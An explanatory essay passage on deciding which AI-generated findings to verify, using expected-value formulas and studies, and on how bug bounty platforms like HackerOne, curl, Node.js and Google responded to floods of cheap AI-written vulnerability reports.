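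A failed attempt to reproduce a finding is still evidence against it. Suppose 30% of the findings on a list are true, and an agent can reproduce 80% of the true ones and none of the false ones. A finding the agent fails to reproduce then has about an 8% chance of being true. If a missed vulnerability costs $50,000 and a human check costs $100, the team should dismiss only findings with less than a 0.2% chance of being true, so a person should check this one. If the team automatically drops findings that fail the test, it will lose some true ones without knowing it, as with any other filter.

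In the contest, 3 of the 11 patches for real vulnerabilities came without a reproducer. Teams also had to judge 13 alerts from conventional analysis software, 5 of which were false. Three teams relied mainly on matching the alerts to reproducers, which let them confirm alerts but not reject the false ones.

Formal methods have similar gaps. An AI may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks results that the argument needs. Granberry and colleagues note that if the agent's description of a function requires too little of it, CrossHair misses the bug.

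### Claims that a program cannot settle

A program can settle a claim only if someone has stated exactly what would make it true and the computer has access to everything the claim depends on. Lbath and colleagues excluded network configuration and social engineering, in which attackers deceive people, from their review because neither has a comparable check. Finding out whether a compound will make stem cells develop into blood cells takes a laboratory experiment. A warning that a new policy will have harmful effects may be too vague to test, and waiting for the outcome could defeat the warning's purpose.

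A program may be able to check part of the evidence for a finding. Lbath and colleagues used AI agents to gather claims about what AI systems had done from more than a thousand documents, and required a quotation for each value the agents recorded. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, which showed that those quotations were not invented. The script could not check whether they supported the claims, so two of the researchers reviewed every entry in the resulting timeline. For 107 of the 119 entries they kept, they agreed with the AI's rating of how independently the system had worked.

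## Dividing a fixed number of checking hours

Two people could review every entry in a timeline of about a hundred, but many lists contain more findings than anyone has time to check. The team then has to choose an order. Let p be the probability that a finding is true, V its value if it is, and t the average number of hours a check takes:

expected value per hour = pV / t

A team gets the most out of a fixed number of checking hours by checking findings in descending order of hourly return, pV / t. If it plans to spend an hour on findings that return $360 an hour while one that returns $600 an hour stays unchecked, moving that hour to the second gains $240. Once the team follows the descending order, no such move can increase the total return.

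| Finding | Expected value | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% likely, worth $40,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 60% likely, worth $1,000 | $600 | 1 | $600 |
| 90% likely, worth $200 | $180 | 0.5 | $360 |

The least likely finding comes first and the most likely one last. A team with two hours would gain $2,000 on average by checking in this order, compared with $780 if it started with the most likely findings.

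Applying the break-even rule to each finding, the team should stop when the next one returns less per hour than the hour is worth elsewhere. If an hour is worth $100, all three findings are worth checking. If it is worth $400, the team should skip the 90% finding.

The order can be wrong if the estimates are wrong. The 5% finding no longer comes first if its real probability is below 3%, and few teams can tell 3% from 5%. A team that often checks unlikely findings should therefore record how many prove true.

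### When the simple rule fails

The rule assumes that the team can divide its time freely, but a half-finished check is usually of no use. Suppose two hours remain, and the team can choose between a one-hour check worth $700 on average and a two-hour check worth $1,200. If the team follows the rule, it does the one-hour check and no longer has time for the other, so it gains $500 less than it would have from the two-hour check. This loss cannot exceed the expected value of the first check that doesn't fit, so it matters little when the team has time for many short checks.

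Linked findings cause larger errors. Once a team confirms a bug, a second report of it is worth nothing. But if ten findings depend on the same reading of a function, one check may settle them all, and its value should include the nine checks it saves. Findings can also be linked because they bear on the same decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) notes that a few large, high-quality studies often dominate a medical review, so its method stops the search once the evidence is enough for the decision, rather than when reviewers have found a fixed share of the relevant studies. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI judges that compare candidate answers. It requests the next judgment where the verdict is uncertain and could change which answer wins, relative to the resources the judgment would use.

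Deadlines can reverse the order. Suppose the 60% finding concerns a release that goes out in an hour, after which the finding is worthless. Checking it first and the 5% finding second returns $2,600 on average. The usual order returns $2,000, because the release goes out before anyone checks the 60% finding.

### Checking a candidate or generating another

Someone who needs only one success, such as one working proof, can also discard a doubtful candidate and have the AI generate another. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when to do so. Let J be the expected cost of reaching a success when starting afresh. A check costs c and, with probability p, saves J. It is worthwhile if pJ is greater than c, so the threshold is:

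τ = c / J

J itself depends on τ, because a stricter threshold requires generating more candidates but checking fewer. Suppose a check costs $100, and a tenth of the candidates have a 20% chance of success while the rest have a 1% chance. If generating and scoring a candidate costs $1, the best threshold is 18%. The search then takes an average of 50 candidates and 5 checks, which cost $550 in total. If generating and scoring a candidate costs $300 instead, the threshold falls to 0.7%, and every candidate is worth checking.

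Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues also designed an algorithm that generates candidates in growing batches and checks the highest-scoring ones. It needs only scores that never rank a less likely candidate above a more likely one. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the ideal, which is a weak guarantee. In their tests, however, its cost was lower than that of the lowest-cost fixed plan that also always succeeded, by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on programming problems. They tested it only on problems for which the AI had produced at least one correct answer, and the algorithm keeps searching until it finds one, so it cannot help decide when a search is hopeless.

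### What broad screening can add

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, asks how much a cheap, noisy screen can add to a small number of careful checks. In the model, a team screens K records and thoroughly checks at most B of them. A share p of the records would be informative if checked, which here corresponds to a finding being true. Whatever rule the team uses to select records from their screening results:

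hit rate among checked records ≤ p + √(0.35 × J × K / B)

J is the mutual information, in bits, between the screening result and whether the record is informative, so it is zero for a useless screen. The main theorem multiplies this ceiling by B and by the information that one informative record provides, to give an upper limit on the total the team can learn.

Suppose 1% of the records are informative and the screen provides J = 0.001 bits of information, compared with 0.08 bits for a perfect screen. If the team screens ten records for each one it checks, the hit rate can't exceed 6.9%. If it screens forty, the limit rises to 12.8%. Quadrupling the pool therefore doubles the most that screening can add to the 1% base rate, from 5.9 to 11.8 percentage points. Quadrupling J has the same effect, so a better screen can substitute for a larger pool in this formula, and vice versa.

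Real screens may fall far short of this ceiling. If the scores in this example follow bell curves, checking the top tenth gives a hit rate of only about 1.8%. The team checks only the very highest scores, so the benefit of a larger pool depends on them. For a weak screen with bell-curve scores, checking the top hundredth of a larger pool instead of the top tenth raises the screen's improvement over random checking by about half, and checking the top thousandth raises it by another quarter. If a few records score far above the rest, the gain continues. Under a power law with exponent 4, for example, each tenfold increase in the pool raises the improvement by about 78%.

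You's practical test is to double the pool and see whether the best few candidates improve. If they don't, more screening is probably a waste. The model assumes that records are independent, that every check takes the same time and reliably reveals whether a record is informative, and that nobody writes records to fool the screen. The last assumption would be unsafe wherever people are paid for their reports.

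Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI that generates candidates, has them checked and learns from those that pass. If every candidate gets a check, the expected number of discoveries in a round is approximately:

discoveries = budget / (generation cost + checking cost) × r × M

Here M is the share of candidates that are both true and new, and r is the share of those that the checker accepts. If generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $100, a $10,000 budget covers 99 candidates. Free generation would raise this to 100, while halving the cost of a check would raise it to 196. When checking costs far more than generation, checking capacity limits discovery, so a cheaper generator hardly helps, but one with a higher M helps as much as ever. The formula doesn't cover a team that ranks candidates and checks only some of them. Avestimehr and colleagues note that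 the best split of the budget then depends on how good the ranking is.

### When to pay for an AI score and when to call a person

A team may want to know whether a list is worth checking before it commits many hours. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for questions of this kind, such as whether 10% or 20% of the items in a large collection are positive. For each item, SCALE can get a cheap AI score, get a human answer, or get the AI score first and add a human answer only if it would provide enough information to justify its cost. After each result, it updates the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough.

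In the simulations, the AI was right 80% of the time. Acquiring an item cost 1 unit, as did each AI score. The chance of a wrong conclusion could not exceed 1% in either direction. The table compares SCALE's expected cost with the cheaper of two alternatives, using only people or using only the AI.

| Cost of a human check | Saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | none |

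When human checking is cheap, SCALE mostly calls on people directly, and when it is very expensive, SCALE relies almost entirely on the AI. Combining the two saves money at costs in between. At a human cost of 10, lowering the permitted error to 0.01% raised the saving to 39%. But these simulations assume the team already knows the AI's error rates. If it doesn't, people must first label a pilot sample, and the savings in the table exclude that cost. SCALE also tests only a share of the whole collection, so the team still has to find out which findings are true.

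A poor AI judge may not be worth using, however expensive human labels are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the cost of a human label above which adding an AI judge makes an evaluation cheaper, but no such cost exists if the uncertainty from calibrating the judge is too large.

### Diminishing returns from more runs

Running the same AI again on the same material usually finds fewer new problems each time, because it has already reported the ones it finds easily. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a software library for handling images. In each scan, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code, at a cost of about $161. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Of the 243 distinct findings, 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one.

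The table shows how many new findings each scan added on average. The last column is based on a cost of $50 per check and a value of $5,000 per true finding.

| Scan | New findings | Fee per new finding | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 134 | $1.20 | 1.0% |
| 2nd | 32 | $5 | 1.1% |
| 3rd | 18 | $9 | 1.2% |
| 4th and 5th | 12 each | $13 | 1.3% |
| 6th to 10th | 7 each | $23 | 1.5% |

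Ten times the computing produced just 1.8 times as many findings, but the break-even hit rate rose only slightly because the fees remained small compared with the cost of checking. Whether a tenth scan pays for itself therefore depends mainly on how many of its new findings are true, which is unknown because nobody confirmed them.

Other evidence suggests that findings that first appear in later runs are less likely to be true. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk gave AI models the same tasks five times and compared their findings with its own scanner's. Of the findings that matched the scanner's, 84.8% appeared in all five runs, compared with 13.7% of those that didn't match. If a match means that a finding is true, appearing in all five runs has a likelihood ratio of about 6, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 25%. Late findings lack this support because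 the earlier runs did not report them. However, some of the unmatched findings may be real bugs that Snyk's scanner missed.

New confirmed results also drop off quickly when AI agents repeat a task. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. They succeeded on 56 in the first run, seven more in the second and one more in the third, and further attempts added nothing. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that an average run found 68% to 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that the same model found across two runs.

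Checking can remain profitable even as the hit rate falls. In the Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hit rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 100% in the first third of its budget to 88% in the second and 33% in the last, when two of its six reports were new bugs. Checking those six reports at $100 each, plus a third of the model's fees, comes to about $670. Its bugs were worth about $3,600 each on average, so the last third was still very profitable. Grok 4.7 did worse in its last third because its hit rate was lower and its fees were about twenty times higher.

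To decide when to stop, a team should log four numbers for every run: the fees, the reports left after removing repeats, the hours spent checking them, and the distinct true findings. Another run is worthwhile if:

expected new true findings × V > fees + w × expected checking hours

The latest runs are the best guide to the expected numbers, but it is safer to combine several of them than to rely on one. Even if all 18 new findings from a third scan were false, the hit rate for such findings could still be as high as 15%.

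The Good–Turing method gives a quick estimate of how much a generator is repeating itself. If 30 of 100 reports describe something that appears only once among them, the next report has about a 30% chance of describing something not yet among them. Avestimehr and colleagues warn that this figure includes false findings and ones already known from earlier batches. To estimate the share of reports that are both true and new, a team has to check a sample for both.

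Repeated scans can't find vulnerabilities in places the method never examines. The version of Pillow used in the ten scans contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed. Only five of these were in places that GPT-5-mini judged. The ten scans together reported four of the five, but no number of repeats could have found the other 16. A different tool may add more than another run of the same one. In a test on wolfSSL, an encryption library with 64 known vulnerabilities, the system from *The History Is the Detector* found 35 using two different models, and three other systems found eight that it had missed.

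### Spot checks of a bundle of claims

An AI report may contain dozens of claims that people will accept or reject together. A reader with little time might check a few at random and trust the whole report if they hold up. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much trust this justifies. Suppose a report is either entirely correct or contains f false claims among its n claims. The chance that b random checks miss every false claim is:

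q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If the report had a probability p of being entirely correct beforehand, the probability after a clean spot check is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table assumes a prior probability of 50% and two false claims in an unreliable report.

| Claims in the report | Probability correct after 5 clean checks | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
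|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Raising the probability that a report has no false claims from 50% to 80% takes clean checks on half its claims, however long the report is. Five clean checks on a report with 80 claims raise it only to 53%. Longer reports need more checks because two false claims are harder to find among 80 than among 10. Estimating a hit rate is much easier, because a sample of 200 is about equally precise for a list of 5,000 findings and a list of 30,000.

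Padding a report with easy, correct claims therefore makes it more likely to pass, but makes a pass weaker evidence that the report is reliable. The effect is much smaller if the number of errors grows with the report's length. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable report were false, the probability that a report was reliable after five clean checks fell only from 82% with 10 claims to 76% with 80.

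Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these numbers in simulations with claims from two fact-checking datasets. The simulated checks were random and always correct, as the formula assumes, so the agreement doesn't show how well the formula describes real reports. Real claims also differ in importance. A reader who cares about three conclusions out of 80 claims can check only those three and whatever they rest on. Asking the AI for a shorter report would also leave fewer claims to check.

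### Sampling the findings that nobody checked

A team that follows the ordering rule never checks its low-ranked findings, so it never learns whether they were ranked correctly. If an AI wrongly gives a whole class of real bugs a probability of 0.1%, the team keeps checking other findings and the error stays hidden. Mistakes also stay hidden when a filter or a hurried reviewer wrongly dismisses findings. The team can detect such errors by reserving a small part of its hours to check a random sample of the low-ranked and dismissed findings.

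Suppose a team has 2,000 findings that ranked too low to be checked. It checks 100 of them at random and one proves true, which suggests that about 20 of the 2,000 are true, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 110. The estimated rate of 1% is below the 2% needed to break even when a check costs $100 and a bug is worth $5,000. But the interval extends to 5.4%, so the team should sample more before discarding the rest.

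*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) gives an example from a literature review. After a second screening left 591 papers excluded, a reader who had not made the original decision re-read 122 of them. The sample included at least two papers for each of the 41 reasons for exclusion. After weighting the results by how common each reason was, the reviewers estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. That implies about 21 more relevant papers among the 469 that nobody re-read, so the reviewers could estimate that they had kept 98.6% of the relevant papers their searches had returned. The sample could not reveal relevant papers that the searches had missed, just as a sample of an AI's dismissed findings can't reveal bugs that the AI never reported.

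## Reputation and submission limits on bug bounty platforms

A team that runs its own AI also checks what the AI finds, so it has a reason to stop when checking is no longer worth the effort. In a bug bounty programme, the sender collects the bounty if a report proves true, but the receiver does the checking and loses that time if the report proves false.

If b is the bounty and s is the sender's cost of producing and sending a report, the sender gains on average when hb is greater than s:

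sender's break-even hit rate = s / b

The receiver has to subtract the bounty from the value V of a true finding. If every check takes t hours at a cost of w an hour:

receiver's break-even hit rate = wt / (V − b)

Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* puts curl's average bounty at $1,220. At that bounty, if finding a real bug is worth $5,000 to the receiver and checking a report costs $100, the receiver breaks even when 2.6% of reports are valid. The sender's break-even rate depends on how much work goes into a report.

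| How the sender works | Cost per report | Sender's break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours by hand at $50 an hour | $100 | 8.2% |
| AI report, with a few minutes of reading | $10 | 0.8% |
| AI report, sent unread | $1 | 0.08% |

When a report costs $100 to write, a sender who wants to profit has to be more selective than the receiver needs them to be. When it costs $1, the sender can profit even if only one report in 1,000 is true. If 0.5% of these $1 reports are true, the sender gains about $5 per report on average and the receiver loses about $81.

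### Reputation, Signal and trial reports

HackerOne penalises false reports by deducting Reputation points instead of charging money. Each account starts with 100 points, and its total can't fall below zero. The table combines the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation* and *Signal & Impact*.

| How the receiver closes the report | Reputation | Counts towards Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved (a valid report) | +7 | Yes |
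| Duplicate of a valid report that is neither resolved nor public yet | +2 | No |
| Informative | 0 | No |
| Not applicable | −5 | Yes |
| Duplicate of a "not applicable" report, or of a resolved one that is already public | −5 | No |
| Spam | −10 | Yes |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on its size relative to the programme's average. Because Reputation is a running total, a sender can build it up by submitting many reports. HackerOne therefore added Signal, the average number of points per report, excluding bounty bonuses. In its example, two people each have 141 Reputation points, but one has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09. HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports.

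If none of a sender's reports is spam, Signal depends only on h, the share of the counted reports that are valid:

Signal = 7h − 5(1 − h) = 12h − 5

A programme can require a minimum Signal, measured over the past 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* allows any minimum from −1.0 to 7.0, or none. The formula converts each value into a hit rate.

| Minimum Signal | Share of counted reports that must be valid | HackerOne's description |
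|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | Excludes only people with a consistently negative record |
| 0.0 | 42% | The default for most programmes |
| 1.0 | 50% | A good start for new programmes |
| 3.0 | 67% | Top of the range for programmes with too many reports |
| 7.0 | 100% | The highest possible setting |

These shares are far above the receiver's break-even of 2.6%. They leave out duplicates and informative reports, so the hit rate across everything a person sends can be lower. Signal discourages some reports that a receiver would want, because a valid report earns the same 7 points towards Signal whether the flaw is trivial or critical. A sender who is 20% sure of a flaw worth $50,000 should report it, but would lose 2.6 points on average by doing so.

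People who don't meet a programme's minimum requirements can still send trial reports. Each person has three, shared across all such programmes. A valid report to any programme restores all three, and a duplicate of a valid report can restore one. Someone who uses up all three without success has to wait 90 days, which allows about 12 reports a year. HackerOne's earlier rules allowed five every 30 days, or about 60 a year. A sender who gains $5 per report from unread AI output would make only about $60 a year from 12 reports, so the limit stops people from profiting by sending reports in bulk.

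### What the early limits achieved

Bug bounty programmes had low hit rates before AI-written reports. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) compares programmes by "clear signal", the share of reports that lead to a fix, which was 4% at GitHub, 5% at Facebook and 7% at Google. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites invalid-report rates of 54% on HackerOne before it began to act on the problem in 2015, and 34.5% on Bugcrowd's public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015.

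HackerOne introduced Reputation in October 2014 and, three months later, limited how often people with low Reputation could submit. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two shares that HackerOne published.

| | Led to a fix | Duplicate or "won't fix" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Reputation | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| With Reputation | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With Reputation and the limit | 23% | 41% | 36% |

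By the time HackerOne launched Signal Requirements in 2016, the share of invalid reports had fallen to 28%, and 10% of the senders had submitted half of those reports, according to *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. Laszka and colleagues report that the share then fell to about 25%.

The rules may not explain all of the improvement. HackerOne was growing quickly and also ran invitation-only programmes, where 85% of reports led to a fix or were at least technically reasonable, compared with 53% in public ones. If the share of invitation-only programmes grew, the average would have improved even if no sender had changed their behaviour. The percentages also don't measure how many valid reports people stopped sending.

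### A model of how senders respond

Laszka and colleagues model senders who divide their time between searching for vulnerabilities and validating what they find. A sender who searches for x hours makes D(x) discoveries, of which a share r are real. Validating for y hours establishes whether I(y) of them are real. Each extra hour of either activity achieves less than the one before. The sender reports every discovery except those that validation has shown to be false, so:

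valid reports = r D(x)

invalid reports = (1 − r)(D(x) − I(y))

sender's payoff = b r D(x) − W(x + y)

Here W is the value of the sender's time per hour. Validation reduces the number of invalid reports but doesn't increase the sender's payoff, so the sender does best by not validating. Raising the bounty makes the sender search for longer but doesn't give them a reason to validate.

Laszka and colleagues use a model to compare three policies. The receiver can accept reports only from senders with a minimum share of valid reports, as Signal Requirements do. It can limit the number of reports per sender. Or it can deduct a penalty from the sender's earnings for each invalid report. They call this last policy a validation reward because senders earn more if they validate their reports.

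In their numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the receiver, each check costs 1, and one in five discoveries is real. Without any policy, the best bounty is 2.07. The next table shows what their formulas give for 100 identical senders at that bounty.

| Policy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Receiver's gain over no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 114 | – |
| At least 74% of reports must be valid | 21 | 8 | 70% |
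| At most 0.2 reports per sender | 19 | 1 | 55% |
| Penalty of 0.17 per invalid report | 20 | 0 | 69% |

Under every policy, the receiver loses between a quarter and a third of the valid reports, because a sender who has to validate earns less from each discovery and so searches less. The receiver still gains overall. With the accuracy requirement, it saves 106 by avoiding 106 checks, and loses 7 valid reports, which would have brought in about 48 after the bounty and the check. If checks were much cheaper relative to the value of a bug, the same requirement would leave the receiver worse off.

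A penalty of only about a sixth of the cost of a check makes senders validate everything. A limit on the number of reports is the hardest policy to set, because the benefit drops quickly if the limit is slightly too strict or too loose. Laszka and colleagues also tried a mixture of senders, some of whom were much slower at validating. The best accuracy requirement then improved the receiver's result by 31%, the best limit by 13% and the best penalty by 52%. The penalty did best because it let each sender validate as much as was worthwhile for them, instead of holding everyone to one standard. When bounties were too low, none of the policies helped.

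The example also suggests how a programme might fare if AI makes discoveries easier to produce but less reliable. At a bounty of 2.07, if fewer than 12.6% of discoveries are real, the receiver loses on the average unvalidated report and does better to close the programme than to run it without a policy.

In the model, senders and receivers never misjudge a finding, no two people report the same bug, and nobody can start again under a new name. AI tools make the last two assumptions especially doubtful, because many people can run the same tool on the same code and open new accounts to submit its output.

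### Deposits and fees

A penalty only works if the receiver can collect it. A programme could ensure this by taking a deposit d with each report and keeping it if the report proves false. The sender's break-even hit rate then becomes:

(s + d) / (b + d)

If a report costs the sender $1 and the bounty is $1,220, a deposit of $32 raises the sender's break-even hit rate from 0.08% to 2.6%, the same as the receiver's. A deposit of $100, enough to cover the whole check, raises it to 7.7%. The larger deposit would discourage reports with hit rates between 2.6% and 7.7%, which the receiver would gain from checking even without a deposit. The smaller deposit would cost a sender whose reports are 90% true only about $3 per report on average.

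Stuart Schechter proposed a stricter version, in which testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues object that this would keep many people from reporting, and say this is why real programmes don't use it. But the idea still appeals to some people who receive reports. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote of people who sent curl worthless AI reports: "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time."

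A deposit also gives the receiver a financial reason to reject valid reports, so a neutral party might have to settle disputes. It makes little sense where there is no bounty, because someone who reports a flaw as a favour would risk money with no chance of a reward.

### What happened when AI made reports cheap

Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, tightened its rules after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum Signal of 1.0 but at first let new researchers without a Signal keep reporting. On February 19 the project ended that exception and told newcomers to contact its security team on Slack instead. It gave no reason, but an exception for newcomers is easy to exploit if anyone can open a new account.

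Node.js has not published hit rates from before and after the change. It also stopped paying rewards that spring, when the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded them, paused its payouts (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Any later improvement could therefore be due to either change.

The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026. It had already tried banning people who sent worthless AI reports and asking every sender about AI use. But the share of reports that it confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). If four people each spend an hour on a report, the receiver's break-even hit rate with the earlier values is 11%, so the programme would have gone from worthwhile to loss-making.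 TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that worthless reports stopped being a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty. But reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to his weekly letter of April 11, 2026. The project stopped accepting reports for all of July. Since October 26 it has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes this change entirely to the number of reports.

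AI models also improved during those months, which could explain the better reports without any change in incentives. Google's experience suggests that better models alone were not enough to improve reports. Its open-source programme continued to offer $100 to $31,337 per vulnerability. At the top reward, a sender who spends $1 on each report breaks even if about one in 31,000 is true.

In March 2026 Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding reports of certain minor flaws. *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) describes this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for "higher-quality proof". *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that some reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes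 in places where they did no harm.

These rules did not stop the flood of automated reports. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. In its announcement, quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and plans an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google also directs people to a programme that pays for security improvements to the code, which take more work to produce than a report.

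Later that month, in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg described the AI-assisted reports to curl as "typically accurate and correct", though too wordy. People could use the same AI models on both projects, but only Google was paying for reports. This fits the prediction that a bounty attracts reports with very low hit rates once they take almost no effort to send. However, the comparison covers only two organisations, which differ in their code and in what they count as valid, and Google has not published a hit rate.

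### Whether limits turn away real vulnerabilities

Casey Ellis, who helped to build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, accepts limits on who may report as a way to buy time, but *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) calls them "the wrong answer" in the long run, because a vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. Ellis reckons that a false report takes the receiver an hour. A receiver who rejects a true one misses the bug and may lose the sender's future reports, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Ellis would rather educate senders, give them better tools and fix how receivers process reports.

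HackerOne's 2015 figures allow a rough test of this objection. The top tenth of its researchers found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. Of every 1,000 reports at the time, about 230 led to a fix, 410 were duplicates or similar, and 360 were invalid. Suppose the bottom half sent 60% of the invalid reports, half of the duplicates and 5% of the valid ones. About 12 of its roughly 430 reports would then have been valid, a hit rate of 2.7%. If a valid bug was worth $5,000 and a check cost $100, those reports would have been just about worth checking.

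The bottom half's share of valid reports is unknown, but it can't have been above 20%, which would have meant a hit rate of about 10%. Excluding these people entirely could therefore have done receivers more harm than good. Excluding them makes more sense for a team that can't check everything, because any time it spends on these reports is taken from better ones.

Recent figures also suggest that many reports are real. According to a talk that Ellis relays, Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, and the share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites HackerOne figures showing that about a quarter of the 46,947 submissions in March 2026 were valid and exploitable. HackerOne's overall hit rate is therefore still well above a break-even rate of 2.6%, although some programmes receive much worse reports.

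Trial reports partly answer Ellis's objection. Someone with a poor record and one real vulnerability can still report it, and if it proves valid, they get all three trial reports back. The restriction mainly affects people who want to send many uncertain reports, but it can also delay someone who has just used three trial reports on honest mistakes. Node.js accepts no HackerOne reports from newcomers, so they depend on somebody answering a message on Slack.

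A team that receives reports can also use track records to decide which to check first, without refusing any. A sender's past hit rate is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that their next report is true, and the team can use it to rank reports by expected value per hour. Lee (2026) explains in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne already considers researchers' Signal when it routes reports to its staff. Some reports still go unchecked when the team runs out of hours, but ranking lets a likely critical flaw from an unknown sender go ahead of a trivial one from a trusted sender.

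### Track records for AI systems

An AI system can build a track record much faster than a person, because it may produce hundreds of findings in one scan. A receiver could record what share of the findings from each combination of model and prompt prove true, and use that share as a starting estimate for the next batch.

A sender's record depends heavily on how receivers classify the findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, of which five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs and four were wrong. If HackerOne's rules applied and curl closed the ordinary bugs as informative, they would not count, and the scanner's Signal would be 1.7, enough to meet Node.js's minimum. If curl closed them as not applicable, the Signal would be −3.7, below every minimum that HackerOne offers. Curl's new policy has a similar effect on human senders. Curl now closes reports of low and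 medium severity on HackerOne as informative, so even a true report adds nothing to the sender's Signal.

Signal also ignores duplicate reports, which distorts it further. Lee reports more duplication on open-source code, where several researchers run AI tools on the same files. Someone who only forwards what a popular model finds could submit mostly duplicates and still keep a good Signal. A record meant for AI findings should therefore count distinct true findings.

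Small records are not enough to tell one source's hit rate from another's. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of June 12, 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues, of which the project had confirmed one as a vulnerability by then. That is a hit rate of 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 22%. The interval for OSS Scanner's five in 45 is 4.8% to 23%, so the two sources could easily have the same hit rate. The two sources also searched the code at different times, and the first search may have left fewer bugs for the second.

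A record also loses its value when the model or prompt changes, and a model can change while keeping the same name, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did in the tests of reference checkers. So HackerOne's 365-day window could mix results from several quite different systems. A receiver could start a new record for each version and check a random sample of its first findings, but only if the receiver knows when the version changes. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model OSS Scanner uses or how often it scans a project again.

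It is therefore more practical to keep a record for the person or company that submits the findings than for the model. HackerOne holds researchers responsible for what they submit, whether or not a tool wrote it. It also lets companies take part under a single profile and name. A company that switches to a worse model damages its own record, so it has a reason to test the new model first. A record attached only to the model would not affect the people who profit from submitting its reports.

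Such a record deters bad reports only if the sender can't abandon it. If new accounts are free, a sender with a bad record can open one and be treated as a newcomer. At three trial reports per account, sending 1,000 takes 334 accounts, which a script could open if nothing prevented it. A platform can make new identities hard to obtain, or it can restrict newcomers, as Node.js did, which also turns away honest ones.

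Bugcrowd and HackerOne, the two large platforms, both introduced identity checks in 2026. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* requires a government document and a live selfie before anyone can report to its managed bounty programmes, because many poor reports came from new or rotating accounts. HackerOne introduced a similar rule between July and September, partly to keep reputations tied to verified people, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. This is a change from HackerOne's promise in *Introducing Reputation* to keep core functions accessible to new and anonymous users. Lee reports that the ratio of good reports to bad ones is improving but gives no figures, and HackerOne introduced several other measures at the same time.

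People who can't or won't identify themselves can still report vulnerabilities to HackerOne's disclosure programmes, which don't require an identity check and don't have to pay for reports. Senders can also escape a bad record there by opening a new account, but they have less reason to send reports that are probably false when there is no bounty.

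## When false alarms make findings worthless or harmful

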